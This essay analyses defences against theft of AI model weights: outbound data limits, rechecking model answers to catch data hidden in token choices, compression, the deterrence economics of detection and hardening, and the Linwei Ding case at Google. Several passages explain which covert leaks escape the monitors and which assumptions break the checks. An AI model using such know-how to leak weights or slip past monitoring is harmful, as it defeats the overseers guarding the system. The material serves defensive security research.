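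Halving either *B* or *f* doubles *T*, so a lab that has 100 days and wants 200 can tighten the limit or improve the checks, whichever is cheaper. But halving the limit from 1,000 GB to 500 GB adds 100 days when *f* is 1 per cent and 200 days when it is 0.5 per cent. The two are therefore complements when measured in days, as in the toy model with *h* × *d*, even though a lab can use either to reach a given target.

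In practice, the outbound limit can't be zero because it has to leave room for the answers users are waiting for, and the checks can't catch everything because they have to tolerate some harmless variation in those answers. How far a lab can rely on the limit alone depends on how much legitimate traffic it has. If a server that only the lab's own researchers use sends out 10 GB a day, a limit at that level means that stealing 1,000 GB would take 100 days, even without checks. For a public service that sends out 1,000 GB a day, a limit at that level would allow the same theft in one day, so any further delay has to come from checks.

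The kind of output matters even more than the number of users. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that an average user receives about 30 kilobytes of text a day. Adding an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video raises that to about 1.2 gigabytes. For 100 million daily users, text alone comes to 3 terabytes a day, and the full mix comes to more than 100,000 terabytes. A limit high enough for the full mix would also let a 1-terabyte model leave in about a second. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from the systems that send finished images, speech and video to users. The limit on the language model's servers then has to allow only for that model's own output.

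### Checking answers by producing them again

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and then draws one at random. The random numbers come from a formula whose starting value is called the seed, so a second computer with the same model, request and seed should draw the same tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues use this to check a server that a thief may control. The lab logs every request, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server runs the same model on a random sample of these records and compares the results. If an answer contains a token that the second run was very unlikely to produce, something other than the model may have chosen it.

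This takes less computing than running the whole service twice. The trusted server already has the answer, so it can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another, which makes checking an answer several times more efficient than generating it. The server also has to check only a sample. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, however large the total traffic is. For the same chance of including at least 100, the lab has to check 12,460.

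The two runs can differ even when nobody has tampered with anything. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the result depends slightly on the order of the steps, which can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same request and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95 per cent of the points in the answers, every run that had got that far continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8 per cent for a Llama model they ran themselves under more controlled conditions.

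A thief has to hide the stolen data in this leftover variation. If *k* different tokens would pass the check at some point in an answer, his choice among them conveys at most log₂ *k* bits, which is one bit for two tokens and none for one. Without checks, he could use any token in the vocabulary and convey up to about 16 bits. Suppose one token in 50 has two acceptable versions and the rest have one, a simplification that Rinberg and colleagues base on their experiments. The thief then averages at most 0.02 bits per token, and *f* is about 0.1 per cent.

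### A limit on what any thief can hide

Rinberg and colleagues wanted a limit that would hold even against methods nobody has thought of, so they describe the problem as a game.

The game starts with a random string of *n* bits, which stands in for the weights. The thief has to convey the string in an answer, which a checking program called the warden examines. If the warden flags the answer, the thief loses. Otherwise, an accomplice outside tries to reconstruct the string, and the thief and accomplice win only if every bit is right.

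Two numbers describe how good the warden is: its false-positive rate on honest answers, and how much better the thieves do than by guessing, which would succeed with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. If the warden would let through at most 2ᵐ different answers to a given request, the thieves can't reliably convey more than *m* bits. For example, a 20-bit string has about a million possible values, so if 1,024 answers (2¹⁰) would pass, the thieves can win at most about once in 1,000 games.

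This holds however clever their code is, and even if the accomplice knows the seed and the model's probabilities. The check therefore acts partly as a barrier, because it limits how fast a thief can send data out without risking an alarm, though it won't catch every thief.

### The result for a 30-billion-parameter model

Rinberg and colleagues tested four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (weights), using 500 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's full capacity, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. (They write "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the one-day figure is correct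 only for gigabytes.) In a further test, requests of up to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate. The abstract gives it as less than 10⁻², or one harmless token in 100, while the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² *per cent*, or one in 10,000. The lower figure is probably right, because the paper's graphs show the rate in per cent and a later test of a similar alarm on a 3-billion-parameter model also implies roughly one in 10,000.

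A lab that rechecked a billion tokens a day would get about 100,000 false alarms at the lower rate and 10 million at the higher one. Either would be too many for staff to investigate one by one. Rinberg and colleagues let each lab decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm, because the right method depends on whether a thief spreads the stolen data over one account, one server or the whole service.

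*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested what happens if a lab skips this step and raises an alarm at the first token in the worst of Rinberg and colleagues' three classes. The alarm went off in 98 to 100 per cent of harmless sequences of 250 answers. It also missed one kind of hidden transfer completely, because it ignored milder irregularities. A lab can therefore probably count on the 0.5 per cent figure only if it also acts on an unusual number of mild irregularities.

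Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose collecting evidence over many answers. The lab first measures how often honest answers deviate from the second run, and by how much. It then keeps a running score, which rises when an answer deviates in a way that has become too frequent and can fall when one doesn't. The lab raises an alarm when the score reaches 200 times its starting value. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, as long as the requests and the servers stay as they were during the measurement.

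None of the harmless sequences in the tests set off this alarm. When the thief couldn't see the seed, the monitor detected the theft in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. Thieves who knew the seed did better, and some who sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 answers.

At 0.03 bits out of a possible 16, *f* is about 0.2 per cent, so stealing the 1-terabyte model would still take more than 500 days. A popular service also produces far more than 250 answers, so a longer test might expose some of these thieves, though not one who stays entirely within the model's normal variation.

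The difference between the two kinds of thief shows that hardening can strengthen detection. The same monitor works much better if the lab keeps the seed on a separate, protected system. Reducing rounding differences between servers would probably help too, because leaks were harder to detect in models with more harmless variation. The monitor missed a leak in one 30-billion-parameter model but always caught a slightly slower leak in a 32-billion-parameter model.

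### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before people can intervene, as when 10,000 servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a response team a chance to notice and stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having.

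In the fast example, each server sends only 100 megabytes of a 1-terabyte model, which takes less than a tenth of a second on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. *B* therefore has to be an automatic limit on the servers' combined traffic. An alarm that needs a human decision can help only once that limit has stretched the theft to days.

With checks in place, the thief must either send more than *f* allows and risk an alarm, or stay below it and take much longer. If he stays below it, the lab gains time even though the checks have detected nothing. But a delay of 200 days protects the lab only if losing the model would matter much less by then. That may be true if the lab is worried about competitors, but a model that is dangerous now may still be dangerous in 200 days.

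### What compression does to the 200 days

The weakest assumption behind the 200 days is *S*, the size of the weights after compression. Brown and colleagues found that a thief can compress stolen weights far more than a lab does in normal use, by about 16 times in a test on a small model and possibly by 100 times or more on large ones. If *S* is 16 times smaller, *T* drops from 200 days to 12.5, and if *S* is 100 times smaller, *T* drops to 2 days.

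The loss may be smaller in practice, because the factor of 16 assumes weights stored at 16 bits each, and labs often run models they have already compressed by a factor of two or four. If the 1-terabyte file is a model the lab has already compressed by a factor of four, the thief can shrink it only by another factor of four and needs 50 days. Brown and colleagues also haven't fully tested the higher figures on a large model.

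A lab can do little about *S*. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress and gained only 3 to 10 per cent, which would extend 12.5 days to about 13 or 14. To get back to 200 days, the lab has to make *B* × *f* 16 times smaller. It could keep *f* at 0.5 per cent and let out 62.5 GB a day instead of 1,000. Or it could keep *B* at 1,000 GB and reduce *f* to 0.03 per cent, but the thieves in Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' tests could use more than that unnoticed. Neither may be possible if customers need the traffic.

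The lost days also leave the rest of the lab's security less time to detect the thief. Even if he hides perfectly in the outbound traffic, the lab may still notice him elsewhere, perhaps in the logs of the server he controls. Brown and colleagues model this as a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so the chance that he finishes unnoticed in *T* days is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. They assume 0.1 per cent a day for a careful thief but say the value depends heavily on the situation. The table also shows results for a lab ten times better at noticing him.

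| Extra compression by the thief | Days needed | Chance that the lab notices in time if *p* = 0.1% | If *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 4 times | 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 16 times | 12.5 | 1% | 12% |
| 100 times | 2 | 0.2% | 2% |

Detection and hardening can switch from complements to substitutes as a lab's security improves. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, extending the theft from 100 days to 200 raises the chance of noticing it by 8.6 points, from 9.5 per cent to 18.1. With *p* at 0.2 per cent, the same extension adds 14.9 points, so better detection has made the delay more valuable. But when *p* rises from 1 per cent to 2, the gain from the extension falls from 23.2 points to 11.5, because the lab would have noticed most thefts within 100 days anyway. The switch comes when *p* × *T* reaches 1, at which point the lab notices about 63 per cent of thefts in time. A lab that expects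 to miss most thieves therefore has the strongest reason to improve both together.

The model keeps *p* the same however much data a thief sends each day, but a thief who sends more is probably easier to notice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

### What the figures assume

The 0.5 per cent limit doesn't apply to a thief who bypasses the checks. Rinberg and colleagues list the conditions it depends on, and the table gives the main ones.

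| Assumption | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| The weights can leave only through the model's answers | The checks never see the theft |
| The server that does the checking is honest | It may approve anything |
| The log is complete and nobody can alter it | The lab checks answers that differ from the ones it sent |
| Nobody can predict which answers the lab will check | The thief can avoid them |
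| The thief can't influence the random numbers behind the answers | Hidden data may look like chance |

A lab needs a good deal of hardening to make these assumptions true. It has to close other routes out of the data centre, isolate the checking server and protect the log from tampering. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest limiting the checking server's outbound traffic, since that server holds a copy of the weights too. The limit can be very tight because the server only has to report its verdicts.

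The scheme also can't detect a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the second run would produce the same answer. It doesn't stop a competitor from training a new model on the answers, which requires no break-in.

On its own, the scheme only flags suspicious output. The lab could hold each answer until it passes the check and regenerate it if it fails. This would block suspicious answers, but the lab would have to check every answer before sending it. A milder response is to lower the outbound limit for any user or server with too many suspicious tokens, which reduces *B* for them without affecting other customers. The lab can also disconnect the server and investigate.

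### Limits that labs already use

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its model weights. The limits were among more than 100 security controls it adopted when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a set of stricter safeguards for more capable models. Most of the controls it described followed practices from other security-conscious organisations, but Anthropic called the outbound limits "a more unique, experimental control".

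Anthropic wants the limits to become low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before someone detects him, even if he has already compromised much of its systems. Security systems can block outgoing data if the amount looks unusual. Anthropic thus presents its limit as a way to give detection time to work, whereas the draft SL5 standard calls for a hardware limit that works when detection has failed. Anthropic's limit can be looser than one that has to make the theft pointless, because it only has to slow the thief until someone detects him.

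Anthropic also reported that this hardening helped improve its detection and response, a benefit the formula leaves out. To set the limits, it had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. Anthropic adds that both the limits and its rule that a second person must approve access to the weights make that access easier to monitor.

The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate *T* for Anthropic's models. The standard didn't cover targeted state attacks or insiders with regular access to the weights. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step in that direction.

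Since then, published work has concentrated on the checks. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote the 2025 paper on rerunning answers and the 2026 paper on collecting evidence over time, but both papers use openly available models and report no results from Anthropic's own service. Rinberg and colleagues thank an adviser for insights from using their scheme in real-world settings, but don't describe those settings or publish data from them. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covers controls on model weights and automatic monitoring of the company's own use of Claude Code, its programming tool.

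### Tests at full scale and on real traffic

The largest model in either set of tests had 32 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion for a model like GPT-4, more than 50 times as many. It is hard to guess whether *f* would be higher or lower at that size, because harmless variation didn't follow model size in the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter model varied the most, with deviations in 87 per cent of its honest answers, and the 32-billion-parameter model had a smaller share of deviating tokens.

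Real traffic may be a bigger problem than size. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran one request at a time. A commercial server handles many at once, and Rinberg and colleagues identify this kind of varying load as the most common source of rounding differences. Commercial services also use shortcuts to answer faster, such as having a small model draft several tokens for the large model to accept or reject. Rinberg and colleagues expect their scheme to work with this shortcut but haven't tested it, and some versions of the shortcut would accept more than one possible token at the same point, which gives a thief more room to hide data. Customers' requests also change over time, so a lab would have to keep remeasuring normal traffic without mistaking a slow theft for an ordinary change.

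A lab could answer most of these questions itself. It could run the checks for several months on answers from its largest model and record how many false alarms they raise under real load. Its red-team exercises could include hidden transfers at different speeds and under different outbound limits. Varying the limit matters because the formula assumes that *B* and *f* are independent, and they may not be. If the lab halves *B* by removing traffic that a thief couldn't have used anyway, such as routine status messages between machines, the thief can use twice the share of what remains, and *T* stays the same.

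## What happens when attackers adapt and the budget is fixed

The calculations so far assume that attackers don't change their behavior in response to the lab's defenses. In Laube and Böhme's model, for example, the chance of a breach depends only on what the firm spends on prevention. But a thief who expects to get caught may not try, and a determined one will look for whatever the lab has neglected. A lab on a fixed budget can't avoid neglecting something, since money it spends on alarms can't go to barriers.

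### Deterring a thief with alarms alone

Suppose a thief gains *G* if he gets the weights and pays a penalty *F* if the lab catches him first. If the chance of catching him is *q*, he can expect to gain

(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *F*.

This is negative when *q* is greater than *G* / (*G* + *F*). Take a criminal who could sell the weights for $10 million and who dreads prison as much as losing $40 million. If the lab catches one thief in ten, he expects to gain $5 million, so he attacks. If it catches three in ten, he expects to lose $5 million and stays away, even though the lab has added no hardening.

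Barriers alone don't deter an attacker if an attempt costs him nothing. If they stop nine attempts in ten and nobody notices the failures, his expected gain falls from $5 million to $500,000, so an attempt is still worthwhile.

The chance of getting caught that would deter him depends heavily on the penalty.

| Penalty (*F*) | Chance of getting caught needed to deter a thief who gains $10 million |
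|---|---|
| $40 million | 20% |
| $10 million | 50% |
| $1 million | 91% |
| None | 100% |

An intelligence officer working from his own capital falls in or near the bottom row, because no foreign court can reach him. His government may face some embarrassment or sanctions, but it can weigh these against the value of a model that was expensive to train. Better detection can still stop such an attack in progress, but it won't deter later ones.

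Even a late alarm can deter thieves within reach of the law. If the lab identifies the thief only after he has the weights, he keeps the $10 million but pays the penalty, so his expected gain is *G* − *q* × *F*. A 25 per cent chance of getting caught is then enough to deter him, although the same alarm would do little to limit the damage if he went ahead. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, a late alarm can't deter him however reliable it is.

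Monitoring also deters thieves only if they know about it. Keeping it secret makes it harder to evade but gives up some of the deterrence.

### When a detector makes hacking more common

*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) finds that a bad detector can be worse than none. A firm benefits, through deterrence, only if the detector flags more than a threshold share of intruders, which depends on what hackers gain and what they risk. The threshold takes a simple form in the model used in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007).

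In their model, a firm's users decide whether to hack it, and the firm decides whom to investigate. An investigation costs *c*, always reveals whether the user is a hacker, and saves the firm *s* if he is. A hacker pays *F* if an investigation exposes him, but he keeps his gain *G* either way, as in the case of the late alarm.

Without a detector, the firm investigates users at random, settling on a rate of *G* / *F*, at which hacking just breaks even. The share of users who hack settles at *c* / *s*, at which investigating just breaks even. If more users hacked, the firm would investigate everybody and hacking would become unprofitable. If fewer hacked, the firm would investigate nobody and more users would hack.

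Suppose *G* is 6, *F* is 10, *c* is 1 and *s* is 10. The firm then investigates 60 per cent of users, and 10 per cent of users hack. Now it installs a detector that flags 80 per cent of hackers and 10 per cent of honest users, and investigates only people it flags. Checking them breaks even if one in ten is a hacker. If *x* is the share of all users who hack, this requires

0.8*x* / (0.8*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*)) = 0.1,

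so *x* is only 1.4 per cent. A weaker detector has the opposite effect, as the last column of the table shows.

| | No detector | Detector flags 80% of hackers, 10% of honest users | Detector flags 50% of hackers, 5% of honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who hack | 10% | 1.4% | 17% |
| Users the firm investigates | 60% | 8% | 30% |
| Hackers the firm catches | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The weaker detector fails because hackers are deterred only if they face a 60 per cent risk of being caught, and the detector flags only half of them. The firm therefore still has to investigate some users who set off no alarm. These users are less likely than average to be hacking, so checking them is worthwhile only when more people are hacking overall. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan found this result, which they call surprising, in an early version of the model presented in *Assessing the Value of Detective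 Control in IT Security* (2002).

They attribute the benefit to deterrence because, as the last row shows, the firm catches the same share of hackers in all three cases, but far fewer people try when it has the good detector.

A firm can avoid the harm by making the detector sensitive enough. In the model, the best setting flags exactly *G* / *F* of hackers, or 60 per cent here. A more sensitive setting adds false alarms and isn't needed to deter hackers. The harm also occurs only if the firm cuts its random checks when it gets the detector. A lab that buys a monitoring tool could keep up its random checks until it knows how many intruders the tool misses.

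Weight theft also gives the firm less reason to investigate. If investigators usually arrive after the weights have gone, an investigation saves much less. If *s* falls from 10 to 2, the share of users who hack when there is no detector rises from 10 per cent to 50, because they know the firm has little reason to look. A lab could avoid this by committing to investigate and press charges even when it can no longer recover anything.

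### A looser firewall once there is a detector

The 2007 paper adds a firewall, which blocks some outsiders before they reach the firm's systems. This models a lab's choice of how strict to make its barriers. A stricter firewall stops more illegitimate outsiders but turns away more legitimate ones, who would have brought the firm business. Insiders don't pass through the firewall, but the detector monitors everybody who gets in.

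In Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu's example, the best firewall on its own blocks 54.8 per cent of illegitimate outsiders and 13.4 per cent of legitimate ones. When the firm adds a well-configured detector, the best firewall is looser, blocking 49.4 and 9.5 per cent respectively. The detector deters some hacking, so wrongly admitting somebody does the firm less harm. The best setting for the detector, however, is the same with or without a firewall. The firewall turns people away without punishing them, so it doesn't change what a user who gets in stands to gain or lose by hacking.

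The published version, *Configuration of and Interaction Between Information Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Cavusoglu, 2009), reports the same pattern and is the most direct formal support for the idea that better detection lets an organisation harden less.

A looser firewall doesn't make the two devices substitutes, though. In the 2007 paper, they are complements if the firm gains more from having both than the sum of its gains from each alone, counting a harmful device's gain as zero. They are substitutes if the firm gains less from both than that sum, but at least as much as from the better device alone. These definitions concern the value of whole devices, whereas the toy model of *h* × *d* concerned the value of one extra unit.

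The table applies the paper's formulas to two firms. The first is the paper's example, where each legitimate user brings in 50. The calculation for the second firm is new and changes only that figure, to 30. Gains are per 100 users.

| | Legitimate user worth 50 | Legitimate user worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy with neither device | Admit all outsiders | Admit no outsiders |
| Gain from firewall alone | 69 | 32 |
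| Gain from detector alone | 99 | 50 |
| Gain from both | 149 | 98 |
| Illegitimate outsiders blocked by best firewall without detector | 55% | 70% |
| Illegitimate outsiders blocked by best firewall with detector | 49% | 63% |

The firewall and the detector are substitutes for the first firm. It would let everybody in even without a firewall, so adding one leaves fewer people for the detector to deter. The devices are complements for the second firm, which would admit no outsiders without a firewall. Having one makes it worthwhile to let some in, which gives the detector more people to deter. Both firms loosen the firewall when they get the detector, even though the devices are complements for the second.

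### When having both is worse than having one

The devices can also conflict, leaving a firm with both worse off than with only one. In the model, this always happens when the detector flags too few hackers to deter them. It can also happen when each device is useful alone.

Suppose the first firm in the table gets a better detector, which still flags 80 per cent of hackers but only 10 per cent of honest users, down from 64 per cent. The share of users who hack drops to 0.5 per cent, and the detector alone gains the firm 444. If the firm also installs the firewall at the setting that was best without a detector, the total falls to 424. That setting turns away 13 per cent of legitimate outsiders, which was reasonable when 4 per cent of users hacked but loses more than it saves when hardly anybody does. If the firm instead adjusts the firewall to block only 22 per cent of illegitimate outsiders,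 the total rises to 447.

The same could happen at a lab that leaves strict controls on its research machines after its monitoring has improved. The controls would delay researchers while preventing very few extra thefts. In the model, the two devices do not conflict when both are at their best settings.

But this large reduction in hardening depends on deterrence. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume that the firm can enforce a penalty at least as large as the attacker's gain, and they warn that a detector may be worth less in practice if the firm can't enforce it. The 2002 paper includes penalties too small to deter. In that case, every dishonest user attacks, and the detector only helps the firm decide whom to investigate.

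The model, like Laube and Böhme's, uses only the average loss, which suits a retailer facing many small frauds better than a lab that could lose its most capable AI model for good. The game is also played only once, so it leaves out a patient state that probes the alarms, withdraws and returns with a better method.

The firewall around the servers that hold the weights may not have a useful middle setting. When outsiders bring little benefit compared with the risk, the best policy in the model is to admit none of them and use the detector to watch insiders. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu suggest military and defence systems as an example. A weight server that few people need to reach is similar, so the model supports isolating it strictly. The argument for looser barriers applies better to the lab's ordinary research machines, where many legitimate people need access.

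### Attackers whom nobody can punish

*Optimal Security Investments in a Prevention and Detection Game* (Barreto, Cárdenas and Bensoussan, 2017) models an attacker who faces no punishment. He pays to search for a flaw in a system. When he finds one, he profits from it in every period until the defender detects the attack and repairs the system, and then he has to search again. Prevention lowers his chance of finding a flaw, and detection shortens the time he can exploit it.

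If future profits count as much as present ones, searching is worthwhile for him when

*b* × *g* / *p* > *k*,

where *b* is his monthly chance of finding a flaw, *g* is his monthly profit from using it, *p* is the defender's monthly chance of detecting him, and *k* is the cost of a month's search. Halving *b* has the same effect as doubling *p*, so hardening and detection can replace each other in discouraging him.

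Detection alone can't deter every attacker, however, because *p* can't exceed 1. Suppose a month's search costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. If a flaw earns the attacker 4 a month, the defender can deter him by detecting at least 80 per cent of attacks each month. If it earns him 10, he will search even if the defender always detects him within the month, and only better prevention can deter him. Barreto and colleagues likewise conclude that detection alone can prevent attacks on systems that yield low profits, but that prevention becomes more important for critical systems.

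An attacker who knows of a flaw exploits it whenever an attack is profitable, whatever the defences. Neither detection nor hardening discourages a state attacker that is already inside the network.

Weight theft differs from this game because the thief gets the whole profit at once, and a later repair doesn't reduce it. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to a state and each attempt costs it $1 billion. The state will keep trying unless its chance of success is below 10 per cent. To deter it, the barriers can let through no more than 11 per cent of attempts if detection stops one in ten of those that get past them, or 20 per cent if detection stops half. Poor odds can therefore deter even a state that doesn't fear punishment, but detection worsens the odds only when it stops the theft in time. Much of the $1 billion may also go on people and access that the state would pay for anyway, in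 which case its chance of success would have to be even lower to deter it.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Barreto and colleagues also ran simulations in which the defender has limited money. With a small budget, the best strategy was to put detection first. A defender who couldn't tell whether an attacker was already inside tended to spend on detection alone. If prevention was cheap or losses were high, the defender instead chose as much prevention as possible. This exception applies to a lab worried about its weights, since its losses would be high. These results depend on the costs chosen for the simulations.

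The defender's goal can matter more than the size of its budget. In *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, Paarporn and Xu study a defender that divides a fixed budget between preventing break-ins and recovering from them faster, where recovery includes detecting the intruder. The attacker also has a budget, and the defender wants to minimise the time its computers spend under the attacker's control.

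Suppose the defender of a single computer spends *x* on prevention and *r* on recovery, and the attacker spends *y*. The chance of a break-in is *y* / (*y* + *x*). With the recovery setting that gives the simplest formula, the average time to recover is 1 + 1 / *r*. The defender minimises the chance of a break-in multiplied by the average recovery time. With a budget of 10, the best plans are as follows.

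| Attacker's budget | Defender spends on prevention | Defender spends on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 14 | 6 | 4 |
| 38 | 4 | 6 |
| 110 | 0 | 10 |

The defender spends more on detection and recovery against stronger attackers, because prevention is less likely to work. RAND's approach does the opposite and relies more on isolation as the attacker gets stronger.

The disagreement comes from the goal. If the attacker can copy the file within moments of getting in, recovering faster doesn't help, so the defender should minimise the chance of a break-in, which means spending all 10 on prevention in every row. A lab with an outbound limit is between these extremes, because faster detection can interrupt the copying.

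How a lab splits a fixed budget also affects which attackers it still faces. Suppose a lab expects 19 attempts by criminals and one by a state over ten years. With strong barriers and weak alarms, each criminal attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the state's has a 30 per cent chance. If the lab then moves money from barriers to alarms, the criminals give up. But the state now gets past the weaker barriers 60 per cent of the time, and the alarms stop only a tenth of those attempts, so its chance of success rises to 54 per cent.

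| Over ten years | Strong barriers, weak alarms | Weaker barriers, strong alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected thefts by criminals | 0.95 | 0 |
| Expected thefts by the state | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Total | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Total thefts fall by more than half, and the lab sees far fewer attacks. But theft by the state becomes almost twice as likely. If a theft by the state would do more than about four times as much damage as one by a criminal, the lab was better off before.

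Attackers can also switch targets. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu leave this out of their model but cite work by Cremonini and Nizovtsev, who found that a security measure helps a firm more when attackers can compare firms and concentrate on the weak ones. This benefits the lab that buys the measure, but if several labs have similar models, a state that gives up on the best-protected one may steal from another, leaving the world no safer.

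### The team that would have to report its own failure

Even a good budget can fail if the people who spend it have no reason to look for breaches. Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014), in *Outsourcing Information Security*, examine firms that hire an outside security company. Neither the firm nor the security company can be certain whether a breach has occurred, and finding one often takes specialised work. Firms usually give prevention and detection to the same company. Each breach the company finds is then evidence that its own prevention failed, and the paper shows that this arrangement gives it a strong disincentive to put effort into detection.

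Hiring separate companies removes this problem, but Cezar and colleagues find that it creates other conflicts of interest and loses the advantages of doing the two tasks together, so the result may be worse. They propose a different contract that improves on both arrangements in several respects.

A lab that rents its data centres may leave both hardening and detection to the company that runs them. A lab that does everything itself can have a milder version of the problem if one manager is responsible for both the barriers and reporting how often thieves get past them. The danger is greatest when the lab has relaxed its hardening because the alarms are quiet, since they would also be quiet if nobody were looking. A red team that reports to somebody else could test for this without splitting the two tasks.

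### Evidence on spending and deterrence

How labs divide their money between hardening and detection now would reveal little about how they should divide it. In *Investment in Information Security Measures*, Safi and Browne describe a pilot experiment in which people divided a security budget in a series of economic games. The participants favoured prevention even though detection and response gave the same return. If security managers share this bias, a lab may harden more than it needs to. It would be more useful to know what a lab changed after its monitoring improved, including which restrictions it lifted, and whether its red team then found the weights easier to steal.

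To measure deterrence, a lab would need to know how many people try to steal from it before and after it announces better monitoring. It can't rely on counts from its own alarms, because better alarms also detect a larger share of attempts. It could instead leave a set of decoy files unchanged throughout and count how often somebody touches them. If criminals touch them less after the announcement and suspected state operators don't, deterrence works on the attackers the models describe but not on the ones labs fear most.

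The size of the penalty matters as much. Courts and police could report what share of identified thieves are punished, and how severely. When the thief is a state, labs and governments could compare what happens after a discovery, such as how long the same group takes to come back and whether it has to find a new way in. A group that returns within days through another route it had already prepared has been set back very little, and each further improvement in detection will set it back about as little.

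## Insiders, and secrets too small for an outbound limit

Isolated networks and hardware login keys keep out people without authorised access, but they do little to stop an insider, such as an engineer whose job requires that access. If the lab took his access away, it would also lose the work he does with it.

Some barriers still apply to an insider. Two-person approval stops him from acting alone, provided the second person really checks. If one employee in a hundred would help a thief, both members of a randomly chosen pair would do so in one case in 10,000. Splitting access limits what he can take to the part of the system he works on. A lab can also let researchers run a model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

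An interface can let researchers run a model without seeing its weights. Algorithmic secrets have no equivalent, because researchers have to know a training method to apply it.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he developed software for the data centres where Google trains AI models, and his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about their chips and systems. He took designs for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and for the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but he took no model weights.

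Google required staff to use badges to enter buildings and two-factor authentication to log in. It used software to monitor data leaving its network, and only employees whose jobs related to the most sensitive files could open them. Automated tools and analysts also compared badge scans with login locations to catch an account in use in one place while its owner's badge was in another.

Ding copied text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the author names and folder locations that the monitoring software relied on, according to The Wire China. Its account of the trial is also the source for several details below.

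| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding uploads the first 129 files |
| July 2022 | He has uploaded nearly 600, including 55 of the 105 that prosecutors call trade secrets |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of these uploads, more than 1,200 documents in all |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads 66 more files, and Google notices |
| 8 December 2023 | He signs a statement that he has deleted everything, and the investigator closes the case |
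| 28–29 December 2023 | An outsider tells Google about his start-up in China; Google suspends his access and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, the day before his flight to Beijing |

Google discovered the theft after 19 months, and only because somebody outside the company had heard that Ding was telling investors in Beijing he was a chief executive. When the investigator questioned him by video on 8 December, Ding was in China, while an intern was scanning his badge in California. Google's systems should have caught the mismatch between his badge scans and his laptop's location but didn't. The intern testified that it wasn't uncommon for employees to scan badges for each other. Labs that rely on a second person's approval face a similar risk, because colleagues may give it as a favor.

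In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven trade-secret convictions stand, though he is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. His sentence was a year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

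Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. The harm to Google may therefore have been small, but only because of what Ding chose to do with the files.

### What would have stopped him sooner

Better detection could have prevented much of this loss, because Ding took the documents over nearly a year. If Google had cut him off after the first day, he would have had about a tenth of them. If it had cut him off after the July upload, 50 of the 105 alleged trade secrets would have stayed inside the company.

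He was hard to notice because Google's software records six million uploads and downloads a day. Even a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would produce 60 false alarms a day, each casting suspicion on an employee who had probably done nothing wrong.

In December, though, Google did have an alarm. The investigator took Ding's word that he had deleted everything and closed the case. Three weeks later, after the tip, Google's staff searched his activity logs and quickly found the earlier uploads. The same search on 8 December would have exposed him without any new sensor, and might have prevented a further loss. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he did this after signing the statement.

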